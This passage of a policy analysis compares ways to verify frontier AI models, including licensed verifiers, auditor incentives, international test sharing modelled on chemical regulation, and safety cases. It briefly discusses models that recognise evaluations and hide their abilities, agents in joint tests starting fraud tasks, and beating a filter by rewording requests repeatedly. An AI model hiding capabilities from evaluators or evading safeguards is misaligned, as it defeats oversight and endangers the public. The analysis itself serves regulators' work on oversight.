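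Several other provisions resemble GLP rules. A named person at the IVO signs each report and certifies that it omits nothing material. The IVO and the developer keep the full report and its supporting material for at least five years. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, much as a regulator can ask for a study audit under GLP.

The June draft allows CAISI to revoke a licence for obsolete methods. The July bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke it on finding that "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete" for checking that a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough. This is one of six grounds for compulsory revocation, and another is that a model the IVO verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

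Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that both bills rely on IVOs, so both need a way to handle a verifier with outdated methods. The July wording may not survive in either bill.

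### When is a verifier obsolete?

The July bill does not define "obsolete". The most natural reading is that a method is obsolete when it can no longer show what the verifier uses it to show, not merely when someone has invented a better one. By that standard, a set of biology questions that every leading model answers well is obsolete for ruling out danger, even if it is still useful for ranking models.

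But an IVO would use many methods, and a licence is all or nothing. If its cyber tests were excellent and its biology tests two generations behind, the Under Secretary would have to either close it or decide that its methods as a whole were still acceptable. With perhaps three or four IVOs in the market, an official would be very reluctant to close one. It would make more sense to suspend an IVO's right to assess one type of risk until it had a new test, and the regulations could perhaps allow this.

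Compulsory revocation also causes trouble if every IVO's methods become obsolete at once, as they would if leading models learned to recognise every available evaluation and hide their abilities. The Under Secretary would then have to either revoke all the licences, leaving developers with nobody to hire, or avoid finding the methods obsolete.

#### Who would decide

The Under Secretary would decide, with advice from panels of experts on particular risks. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill does little to set up this official's office. The bill creates the post in a one-sentence definition but gives the office many duties. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the office would have to issue rules on developers' frameworks and on IVO licences, define which changes to a model count as substantial, and open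 confidential channels for reporting incidents and risks.

The bill also sets no expiry date for a licence. Unless the regulations add one, someone has to ask whether an IVO's tests have become obsolete. The IVO and the developer would notice first, but both have reasons to keep quiet, because the IVO could lose its business and the developer could lose a verifier it knows how to satisfy. Rival IVOs would speak up, but they would have their own interest in the outcome.

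A practical exam every six months would help. The office could give each IVO disguised models like those suggested earlier for ring trials, and an IVO that missed a dangerous ability would lose the right to assess that risk. The exam would test the staff's skill as well as the method, and the decision would depend less on what officials or rival companies thought of the IVO.

The most difficult judgment would remain, because the July bill defines an acceptable level of risk reduction as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No evaluation can measure whether they do, so a private verifier would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death, which is a political decision. Even if the tests were flawless, a developer and its verifier could disagree with most of the public about whether the benefits justify the risk.

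#### What happens to reports already issued

When the FDA disqualifies a laboratory, it can presume that the laboratory's earlier studies are unacceptable. A company that relied on one of those studies may have to show that the problems that led to the disqualification did not affect the study. If the company can't, the FDA disregards the study and may withdraw its approval of the company's product.

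The licensing and verification provisions of the July bill contain no such rule. An IVO must report within seven days if it concludes that one of its earlier findings no longer holds, for instance because a model has shown new abilities. But this duty applies to licensed IVOs, so it seems to end when the licence does. The Under Secretary could order new assessments but is not required to.

The treatment of an IVO's past reports should probably depend on why it lost its licence. If it had misled the government, the FDA's presumption would suit all its reports. If its methods had become obsolete, reports on older and weaker models could stand, and only those issued after the methods stopped working would need replacing. For example, if the office revoked a licence in December because leading models had outgrown a test in July, and reports were due every six months, each client might need one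 or two new assessments.

The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so a worthless report could undermine the approval of a model that millions of people were already using. The consequences would be milder under the FRONTIER Act because the bill sets no binding federal standard for models.

### What outside assessors can do now

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that included a commitment to hire outside auditors. The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, according to the White House, each company is to set up its own safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for technical controls on their models,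 and will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance.

Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December. The published commitment also doesn't specify what the auditor may see, which tests it will run or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. The pledges fall short of the compulsory, independent auditing that ARI and other groups asked the Senate for in September.

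Two of the six had already announced more specific terms. In October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic described giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

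In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Assessment on these terms is an improvement on a system card that the developer writes alone. An assessor who can publish a critical report without the company's approval has some power over the company even without a law. But each company chose its assessors and set the terms, and could presumably offer worse terms next time.

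Redactions are also harder to challenge than they would be under the July bill. The bill lists the permitted reasons, such as trade secrets and national security, and requires the public version to describe and justify each redaction. Federal officials could read the full report, and they or participating state attorneys general could ask for a review of any redaction they thought too broad. The IVO would also have to disclose any important limit on its access, so readers could tell whether it had found no problems or had not been allowed to look for them.

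### Three ways to organise the testing

The proposals and current practice come down to three arrangements, which a government could also combine:

| Who runs the tests | Closest example | Best case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, under government inspection | GLP studies in a chemical company's own laboratory | The people who know the model best test it early and often | Inspectors check the records more easily than the effort |
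| A licensed private evaluator | IVOs in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Competing specialists can improve their methods quickly | The evaluator needs the developer's business |
| Government testers inside the company | SAFE AI Act | The testers don't depend on the developer's money and can use secret information | The government may not have enough skilled people |

#### Developers under inspection

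A developer can test a model throughout its training, has the computing power to do so thoroughly, and knows how the model works better than any outside team will. Inspection would make it risky for the developer to hide a bad result. It would be less effective against mediocre tests done in good faith, because staff under pressure to meet a release date would have no reason to look very hard for an ability that could delay the release.

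#### Licensed private evaluators

Supporters of IVOs mostly argue that the approach is flexible. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which wants verifiers to compete, says the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable in practice. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, calls private organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

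Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would probably be quicker at inventing tests, but an IVO has to follow a plan approved by a federal official. It can lose its licence if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work. How quickly it could change a test would depend on how much flexibility the plan allowed.

The incentives are more worrying. There are about five possible clients, so an IVO with two of them would lose half its business if one left. The July bill forbids large developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result of the annual compliance audit, but it doesn't stop them from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary.

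The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that was licensed at the time of the assessment would keep this protection even if its licence were later revoked. Some immunity is reasonable, because few organisations would take the job if one disaster could bankrupt them. But it removes one of the main reasons for IVOs to be careful, so their caution would depend mostly on the threat of losing their licence.

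#### Government testers

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The evaluators could use classified information about attacks, and their salaries wouldn't depend on a developer's goodwill. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests this could also be faster than creating a private testing industry.

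Bank examiners, Anthropic's model for its METR arrangement, are a mixed precedent for having testers work inside a company. After the 2008 financial crisis, an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. Testers who depend on a developer's engineers for daily help, and may hope to work for that developer later, could also become too deferential. Moving testers between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, though they would know less about each company's systems.

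A government can also have its own reasons to want a particular result. It may be a customer for the model, or it may not want to delay a domestic company in a race with China. Publishing the testers' reports, with redactions, would make it harder for officials to overrule the testers quietly.

### Who pays, and who is qualified

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and many auditors reported figures just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the state regulator in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, paid at a fixed rate from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied with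 the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

Because the experiment made all the changes at once, it can't show which one mattered most. Chemical factories in Gujarat also have little in common with AI companies, and a pollution reading is easier to repeat than an evaluation. Still, an AI regulator could copy all the changes fairly easily by charging developers a fee, choosing the verifier for them and repeating a sample of the tests. Developers would still pay for verification, but they couldn't reward a verifier for being lenient.

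The money involved is small by the industry's standards. The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million now, and allow it to charge fees to IVOs and large developers. If five companies covered the full amount through fees, each would pay $20 million a year. A company that just reached the July bill's top tier would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so its fee would be about 0.6% of that spending. The July bill's registration fee would cover only the cost of running the register of developers.

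CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supported mandatory outside reviews. A company of that size can evidently afford them, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would be as willing to let a regulator choose the reviewer.

Skilled people are scarcer than money. METR is on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of outside assessors, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. Putting six government testers in each of five companies would take 30 people and, at an assumed cost of $500,000 each including overheads, would use up CAISI's entire current budget. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, but the June draft would let CAISI pay technical experts more.

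Strict rules on independence would make the shortage of skilled testers worse. Many people who know how to get the best performance out of a leading model learned it at one of the companies that develop such models, and may still own shares. A rule that excluded all of them would leave the regulator with independent testers who were easy to fool. It would be better to require these people to sell their shares and to bar them from testing their former employer's models for a year or two.

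The shortage could also stop the FRONTIER Act's licensing system from starting. Under the July version, the largest developers' duty to retain an IVO begins up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. The bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but none for the first licence, so if no applicant qualified, the duty would not begin.

For now, a government could get the most from a small staff by dividing up the work. Developers would run most of the tests and keep GLP-style records, and inspectors would check a sample. The government's few experts, or a verifier assigned by the regulator, would repeat the tests on which a release depended. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) describes independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions. A licensed verifier could do this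 monitoring as well as a civil servant, but its staff would need the same access to unreleased models, and someone other than the developer would have to decide whether to rehire the verifier.

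## How one country comes to accept another's test results

A government with few experts can also save work by relying on tests from laboratories in other countries. Chemical regulators have done this since May 12, 1981, when the OECD's Council adopted the rule on Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD). If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical under an OECD Test Guideline and follows Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), regulators in the other member countries must accept the data. The rule is a Council Decision, which, unlike a Council Recommendation, legally binds every member that doesn't abstain, according to the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*.

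The guideline specifies how to do the test, so regulators don't have to argue about the method for each study. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) gives them reason to believe the records, but only if they trust the inspectors. The OECD therefore agreed on a framework in 1989 for countries to recognise one another's laboratory inspections (*Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report*, 2021). Teams from other countries visit each national inspectorate and watch it at work.

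### From a laboratory in India to a regulator in Japan

Suppose a German company wants to sell a new dye in the EU and Japan. It pays a laboratory in India to find out whether the dye causes skin allergies, using the non-animal tests in Guideline 497. The laboratory runs the tests and states in a signed report that it followed GLP. The company sends the same report to the European Chemicals Agency and to the Japanese authorities.

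The Japanese regulators check that the laboratory used an accepted guideline and that Indian inspectors have found it compliant with GLP. If so, the regulators can't make the company repeat the tests in Japan to meet the same requirement. If something in the report looks wrong, they can ask the Indian inspectorate to audit the study.

Jacobs and colleagues point out that governments still set their own data requirements and interpret the results themselves, and that accepting data doesn't automatically mean using them. Japan could put a stricter warning on the dye than the EU does, ban it from some products, or ask for tests that the EU doesn't require. MAD saves companies the most work when countries ask for the same information.

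India takes part although it isn't an OECD member. The OECD opened the system to non-members in 1997 and lists seven full adherents: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. A newcomer starts as a provisional adherent. It must accept other countries' data while it brings its own inspections up to standard, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Thailand joins OECD agreement on mutual acceptance of chemical safety data* (2020). Other countries don't have to accept its data until they are satisfied with its inspections.

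### What the system saves

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that its chemical safety programme saves about €318 million a year, or €310 million after costs. It attributes roughly 97% of the savings to Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD). Pesticides alone make up about two thirds of the savings.

The pesticide figure comes from surveys of governments and manufacturers in April 2018. Companies introduced 11 new pesticides a year, spent €21.5 million on testing each one, and sold them in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. They estimated that without MAD, regulators in each additional region would reject 35% of the data and companies would have to repeat those tests:

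11 pesticides × €21.5 million × 35% × 2.5 additional regions ≈ €207 million a year

The 35% is the weakest number because it describes a world without MAD, which nobody in the survey could observe. The OECD considers it conservative. If the true share were 10%, the pesticide savings would be only €59 million, still about seven times the programme's stated cost of €8.4 million.

That cost covers the OECD's staff and the time and travel of national delegates, but not ring trials or laboratory inspections. Including ring trials would probably make little difference to the result. The OECD published about 45 new guidelines in the decade before the estimate, and validating them at €500,000 each would have added a little over €2 million a year. The €500,000 figure is the upper end of the range in the OECD's *Resources for the validation of testing methods for chemicals*, which leaves out staff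 time.

There are savings in animals too. The OECD estimates that MAD spares nearly 23,000 a year in tests of new industrial chemicals.

### The price of a shared list

National coordinators decide by consensus, which makes tests slow to add and hard to remove. Britain restricted the classical LD50 test at home before the OECD deleted the test's guideline in 2002, but as an OECD member it still had to accept LD50 results from laboratories abroad until the deletion.

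MAD doesn't prevent a country from accepting newer tests as well, but other countries don't have to accept them. A shared list therefore limits a country's freedom to refuse old methods much more than its freedom to try new ones. AI regulation would need the reverse, because the main danger is that regulators keep accepting results from a test that has stopped working.

Čavoški and colleagues describe the European Commission as caught between public demands to end animal testing quickly and its wish to keep international consensus and avoid trade friction. The Commission has departed from international consensus before, for example by adding hazard classes for hormone-disrupting chemicals to those in the international classification system.

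### Guidelines and ISO standards

Governments could instead ask a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to write AI tests. Pohl, Morel and colleagues (2025), in *Setting off on the right path*, compare these standards with OECD guidelines:

| | OECD Test Guideline | ISO-type standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives the work | Mostly governments that need a test for regulation | Mostly industry |
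| How experts take part | Through a national delegation | Through a national standards body |
| Legal force | Countries in MAD must accept the data if the laboratory followed GLP | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Usual development time | 2–5 years | About 3 years |
| Price | Free | Usually a small fee |

Some European standards have more legal weight because companies can use them to show that they comply with an EU law. The EU intends to use standards this way under the AI Act. But this helps a developer only in the EU. Even if every AI company followed the same ISO standard, a regulator in Canada or Japan could still ask for its own test.

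### What happened when AI institutes tested together

AI has no equivalent of the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, but government institutes have begun to compare how they test. They founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In late 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

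#### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test in which the text doesn't answer some of the questions. The results are in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

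| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after corrections | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The teams shared their code and read the model's answers to find out why the maths scores differed. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted the final answer differently. Singapore's score rose by more than six points once the teams had fixed these differences.

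The UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points, about twice the standard error. This may be because the American and Singaporean teams showed the model the same eight worked examples before each problem, while the British team apparently used others. With a legal pass mark of 95%, the model would have passed in two countries and failed in the third.

The gap on SQuAD2.0 arose because the American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other teams kept theirs basic. The network acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably already saturated, but it wanted to learn about the process of joint testing rather than about the model.

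#### Agents in nine languages

A second exercise looked at whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third and largest exercise tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from every member of the network except the US. One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of private information. Singapore gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and people from the participating institutes judged whether the models had behaved safely. Model A behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and Model B in about 23%. With 156 tasks and a single run, the margin of error for one language is about eight percentage points either way.

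Two other AI models judged the same behaviour. They disagreed with the human verdict on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one case, they did not identify a request to move money out of stolen accounts as malicious. People also found some questions hard to judge, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Two countries could therefore have identical records of what a model did and still report different safety scores.

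The Farsi results show how a score can mislead. The Canadian team found that the models often began a harmful task but failed to finish it because they couldn't operate the translated tools. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

The other part of the exercise covered hacking. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on two public benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. They first checked that their set-ups matched, then each changed different settings. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt made no significant difference. Model E barely improved when the limit on how much text it could process and produce was doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens.

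Faults in the tests mattered more. On the easier benchmark, 40% of Model F's failed attempts showed signs of a problem with the test environment, such as a missing file. Model F also solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others, so two institutes that each tried a task once could easily disagree about whether the model could do it. In their detailed analysis, Seah and colleagues find that more randomness in the output made Model E worse and hardly affected Model F, but their summary swaps the two models.

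The participants concluded that institutes should try out settings on a few tasks first, set generous token limits, and check that every task is solvable. This is sensible advice, but the exercise was not a ring trial, because Singapore ran the main fraud and leak tests for everyone and the three institutes in the hacking part mostly divided the work. The small 2024 pilot came closer, because three teams ran the same test separately and compared their scores.

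#### The first shared guidance

In July 2026, the network finished its first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It helps teams decide how far to standardise a test, a problem that came up in the pilot. It recommends scoring all models' answers the same way, but letting evaluators adapt the prompts to each model when they want to know the most it can do.

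The document covers only tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out most tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. It also doesn't cover how to design a new test or interpret the results. A regulator worried about biological weapons or loss of control would need most of what it omits. The guidance is voluntary, and following it doesn't oblige any country to accept a result.

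### What an AI version of MAD would need

Governments don't yet seem to have formally proposed accepting each other's AI evaluations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU is seeking a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. It also describes an open letter that urges EU leaders to support an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed, and to build up the EU's own capacity to verify developers' evaluation results. Either effort could eventually lead to shared testing.

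Compared with MAD, most of the parts are missing or incomplete:

| What MAD relies on | Closest equivalent in AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed Test Guidelines | The network's guidance on automated tests | Agreed and validated tests of dangerous abilities |
| GLP and inspectors whom other countries trust | Outside assessors whom the developers choose | Common rules for records, and government inspection |
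| A legal duty to accept data | None | A binding agreement |
| A substance that stays the same | A named version of a model | Proof that the released version is the one the evaluators tested |

#### Secret tests

Anyone can download a Test Guideline, but AI evaluators need to keep many of their questions private. If ten institutes held the same questions and each had a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 18%. It would be safer for each institute to write its own batch from a common specification, so that a leak would spoil only one batch.

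The Canadian institute has similarly suggested that evaluators publish a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about weapons or hacking, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Results from the classified American benchmark for cyber capabilities, which an executive order set up in June, would be harder for other countries to accept. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the voluntary testing framework by early August. Washington might share details with its closest intelligence partners, but other countries would probably learn the verdict at most. They would then have to accept an American judgement without seeing the data behind it, whereas MAD requires countries to accept only the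 data and lets them draw their own conclusions.

Foreign regulators also need to see how an institute works. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reported in November that the US testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports.

#### Rivalry and reciprocity

China is not in the network, but a testing agreement can be useful without it. MAD is useful even though China, the world's largest chemical producer, is not a full adherent. Other countries can also test many Chinese models without permission, because the developers let anyone download them. To test closed models, they would need access from the developer, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors into its leading AI companies.

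Mutual acceptance is also harder for AI because few countries have leading developers. Many members of MAD both buy and sell chemicals, so they have reason to accept one another's data and to make sure their own laboratories report honestly. In AI, most countries would be accepting results about American or Chinese models. Testing by a third country, such as Singapore or the UK, would reduce the risk of a government testing its own companies too leniently, provided the developer gave the testers enough access.

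#### Models that change

An AI evaluation result covers only the version tested, so a result shared between countries would have to identify that version, including its safeguards and tools, and carry an expiry date.

Developers may offer different versions of a model in different countries. Even with the same version, a result in one language may not hold in another. For example, Model A behaved safely in 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi. Countries could accept a common set of results on dangerous abilities and still test safe behaviour in their own languages.

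### Whether countries should share results

The financial argument for MAD is much weaker in AI. Suppose five companies each release four models a year and spend $5 million evaluating each one. Under the OECD's assumptions about repeat tests and regions, mutual acceptance would save them about $88 million a year in total. This is roughly 0.5% of the five companies' combined AI spending if each only just met the spending threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

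Saving time and skilled staff are better reasons to accept another country's results. If ten regulators each took a month to test a model, one after another, testing would take ten months. They could work at the same time, but there aren't enough good evaluators for ten full teams, and every team with access to an unreleased model adds to the risk of a leak. Small states would gain the most. Kenya's institute, for example, could use other countries' results on weapons and hacking and concentrate on what it knows best, such as how models behave in Kiswahili.

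The main argument against relying on one shared test is that every country would miss the same dangerous models. Suppose three countries each use a different test that misses one dangerous model in ten. If the tests fail independently, one dangerous model in 1,000 gets past all three. In practice, evaluators use many of the same methods and public benchmarks. If half of each test's misses come from a weakness common to all three, about one dangerous model in 20 gets past them all. That is still half as many as would get past a single shared test, as long as a country that finds a danger warns the others.

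Separate tests also produce more false alarms. If each test clears 80% of harmless models and the tests' errors are independent, only 51% would pass in all three countries. Developers would complain and might stop offering some models in the strictest country.

Countries could keep much of the benefit of both approaches by checking reassuring results more thoroughly than alarming ones, as regulators once did with the mouse test for skin allergy. If one institute shows that an AI model can carry out a serious cyberattack, others can quickly check the record. If the institute finds nothing, its team may not have tried hard enough. On SQuAD2.0, for example, the British team's score of 73.3% for Llama mostly reflected the team's basic instructions, and the American team's 82.7% showed that the model could do better.

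Under an agreement to accept each other's AI test results, every member would act immediately on another member's evidence of danger. Before accepting a reassuring result, a member would obtain the full transcripts, score a sample by its own rules, and have one other team try to elicit the dangerous capability. Developers would save less than chemical companies do under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, because they mostly want regulators to accept reassuring results, which would still need these checks.

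## How a regulator decides when no valid test exists

Countries gain little from sharing results if none has a working test. There is already no working test for some AI dangers, because leading models now score too high on the available tests for anyone to rule those dangers out. The regulator still has to decide whether the developer may release the model.

Chemical regulators often lack a valid test too, either because a substance doesn't suit the existing tests or because nobody has validated a test for the effect in question. Annex XI of REACH lets a company leave out a standard test if it can make a good enough argument from other evidence. Regulators use safety margins to allow for some of the remaining uncertainty.

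### Weighing several kinds of evidence

Under Annex XI, a company can argue from the "weight of evidence", meaning that several independent sources support a conclusion even though none would be enough alone. To argue that a solvent doesn't harm fertility, for example, it might combine an old rat study that used too few animals, cell tests for hormone effects, and the health records of factory workers.

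Suppose one substance in five is harmful, and three methods each flag 80% of harmful substances and clear 80% of harmless ones. If one method clears a substance, the chance that it is harmful falls from 20% to about 6%. If all three clear it, the chance falls to about 0.4%, provided the methods make their mistakes independently. If they all make the same mistakes, the second and third results add nothing, and the chance stays at about 6%.

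Regulators can rarely do this calculation, because nobody knows the error rates of an old rat study or a set of factory records. They have to judge how far the sources agree and whether those sources share a weakness. The people Čavoški and colleagues consulted broadly agreed that a regulator could reasonably rely on several different approaches that led to the same conclusion. Most of the EU laws the researchers examined are flexible enough to allow this.

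Companies still find it hard to win such arguments with non-animal methods. Cell tests show what a substance does to a biological pathway, while regulators are used to observations such as a change in an organ's weight. According to Čavoški and colleagues, EU courts also tend to defer to regulators on scientific questions, so companies can't expect much help from judges.

One successful argument concerned chlorothalonil, a pesticide that can harm people who breathe it in. Its manufacturer worked with the US Environmental Protection Agency on a way to assess this harm without a guideline test, using human airway cells and computer modelling. In *New Approach Methodologies in U.S. Chemical Regulation*, Bettmann (2026), who works for the PETA Science Consortium, presents the case as a model of cooperation. Judgement can still be slow. By his account, the agency took the approach to an expert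 panel in 2018 and first used it in a draft risk assessment in 2021.

### Inferring from similar substances

A company can also predict a substance's effects from tests on chemically similar substances, a method toxicologists call read-across. If similar solvents with four, six and ten carbon atoms are all harmless, one with eight probably is too.

Chemicals with similar structures sometimes have different toxic effects. Hexane, a solvent with six carbon atoms, damages nerves because the body turns it into a toxic product. Pentane and heptane, which have five and seven carbon atoms, are much less harmful to nerves. So under Annex XI a company must explain why the structural similarity matters for the effect in question, and the tests on the related substance must be good enough to replace the missing one.

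The European Chemicals Agency often rejects the read-across arguments it checks. Some companies assert that two substances are alike without showing that the body handles them the same way. Others have no study that compares the two directly, or rely on a poor study of the related substance. Weight-of-evidence arguments often fail because the sources, even taken together, leave out something the standard test would measure, such as the effects of long exposure.

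The agency can be strict about which arguments it accepts because, if it rejects one, it can usually order the company to run the standard test. An AI regulator that rejected a developer's argument might have no better test to require, so it would have to choose between extra safeguards, a delay and a refusal.

### Safety margins

Toxicologists can find the highest dose that has no visible harmful effect in animals, but the safe dose for people may be lower. By convention, they divide by 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others:

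50 mg/kg a day ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.5 mg/kg a day

For a 60 kg person, the limit is 30 mg a day. If an important study is missing, the regulator may divide the limit again by up to 10, to as little as 3 mg. This gives the company a good reason to pay for the study.

The margin is less exact than it looks. If none of ten animals shows an effect at 50 mg/kg, the true share affected at that dose could still be as high as 26%. According to a European Commission document quoted by Čavoški and colleagues, most chemical risk assessments don't quantify how likely or how severe the remaining harm is, and policymakers have to decide how much of it is acceptable.

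An AI regulator could use margins too. Suppose experts believed a model able to complete 100-hour hacking tasks would be dangerous. The regulator might divide the 100 hours by 2 in case the testers hadn't drawn out the model's best performance, and by 3 because users will find better tools after its release. It would then require extra safeguards for models that can complete tasks of about 17 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours for public models is already higher, although it comes mostly from ordinary software tasks.

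Nobody knows whether 2 and 3 are the right numbers, or whether 100 hours is. Toxicologists also had little evidence when they chose their factors of 10, but they have since had decades to compare animals with people.

### When a test can't rule out a danger

A simpler rule is to treat an inconclusive result as a positive one. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had reached the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help with making a known weapon. Although it had not established that the model had reached this threshold, Anthropic added filters for weapons-related requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. It described the step as precautionary and provisional. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological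 risks with ChatGPT agent, a product that could carry out tasks on the web.

Anthropic's newer models reach its lower threshold. But the company judged only "with some uncertainty" that its September model fell short of the higher one. This seems to be a weaker standard than the one it used in 2025.

OpenAI applied the stricter rule to GPT-6 Astra before its release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists further measures, including tighter isolation of the model and an alignment evaluation the model must pass before staff can use it.

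Anthropic, by contrast, insisted that month that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It may have been right, since its models and safeguards differed from OpenAI's. But both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders had no common rule for judging either decision.

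If a regulator wrote the precautionary rule into law, the burden it imposed would depend on the safeguard. Filters on biology questions annoy some legitimate researchers, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with the protection they offer against a weapon. But if nobody has a safeguard that works, for instance against a model that hides its abilities, regulators would have to hold back every model that the test can't show to be safe, which they would find very hard to keep up for long.

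### Safety cases

A developer that can't show its model is too weak to be dangerous can still argue that the model is safe to release for other reasons. It can make that argument in a safety case, a document that breaks a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

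In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that an AI developer might make:

- The model can't cause the harm.
- Controls around the model would stop it.
- The model could cause the harm but reliably won't.
- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

The last is meant for much more powerful systems. For biological weapons, a leading developer now relies mostly on the second argument, because its models are too capable for the first. Its safety case might look like this:

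| Claim | Evidence | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Filters block dangerous requests | Experts tried to get past them and mostly failed | How long did they try, and did they have the tools a real attacker would? |
| Staff catch people who keep trying | Records of suspended accounts | Can someone open a new account the same day? |
| Nobody can steal the model and remove the filters | An outside security test | Did the test include employees and foreign intelligence services? |

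The reviewer also has to assess the developer's claims together. Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who rewords the same request 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. The filter's success rate is therefore of little use without evidence on how the system handles repeated attempts, which is the most important part of the developer's case.

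Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. AI developers who have released several models without disaster could easily make the same assumption.

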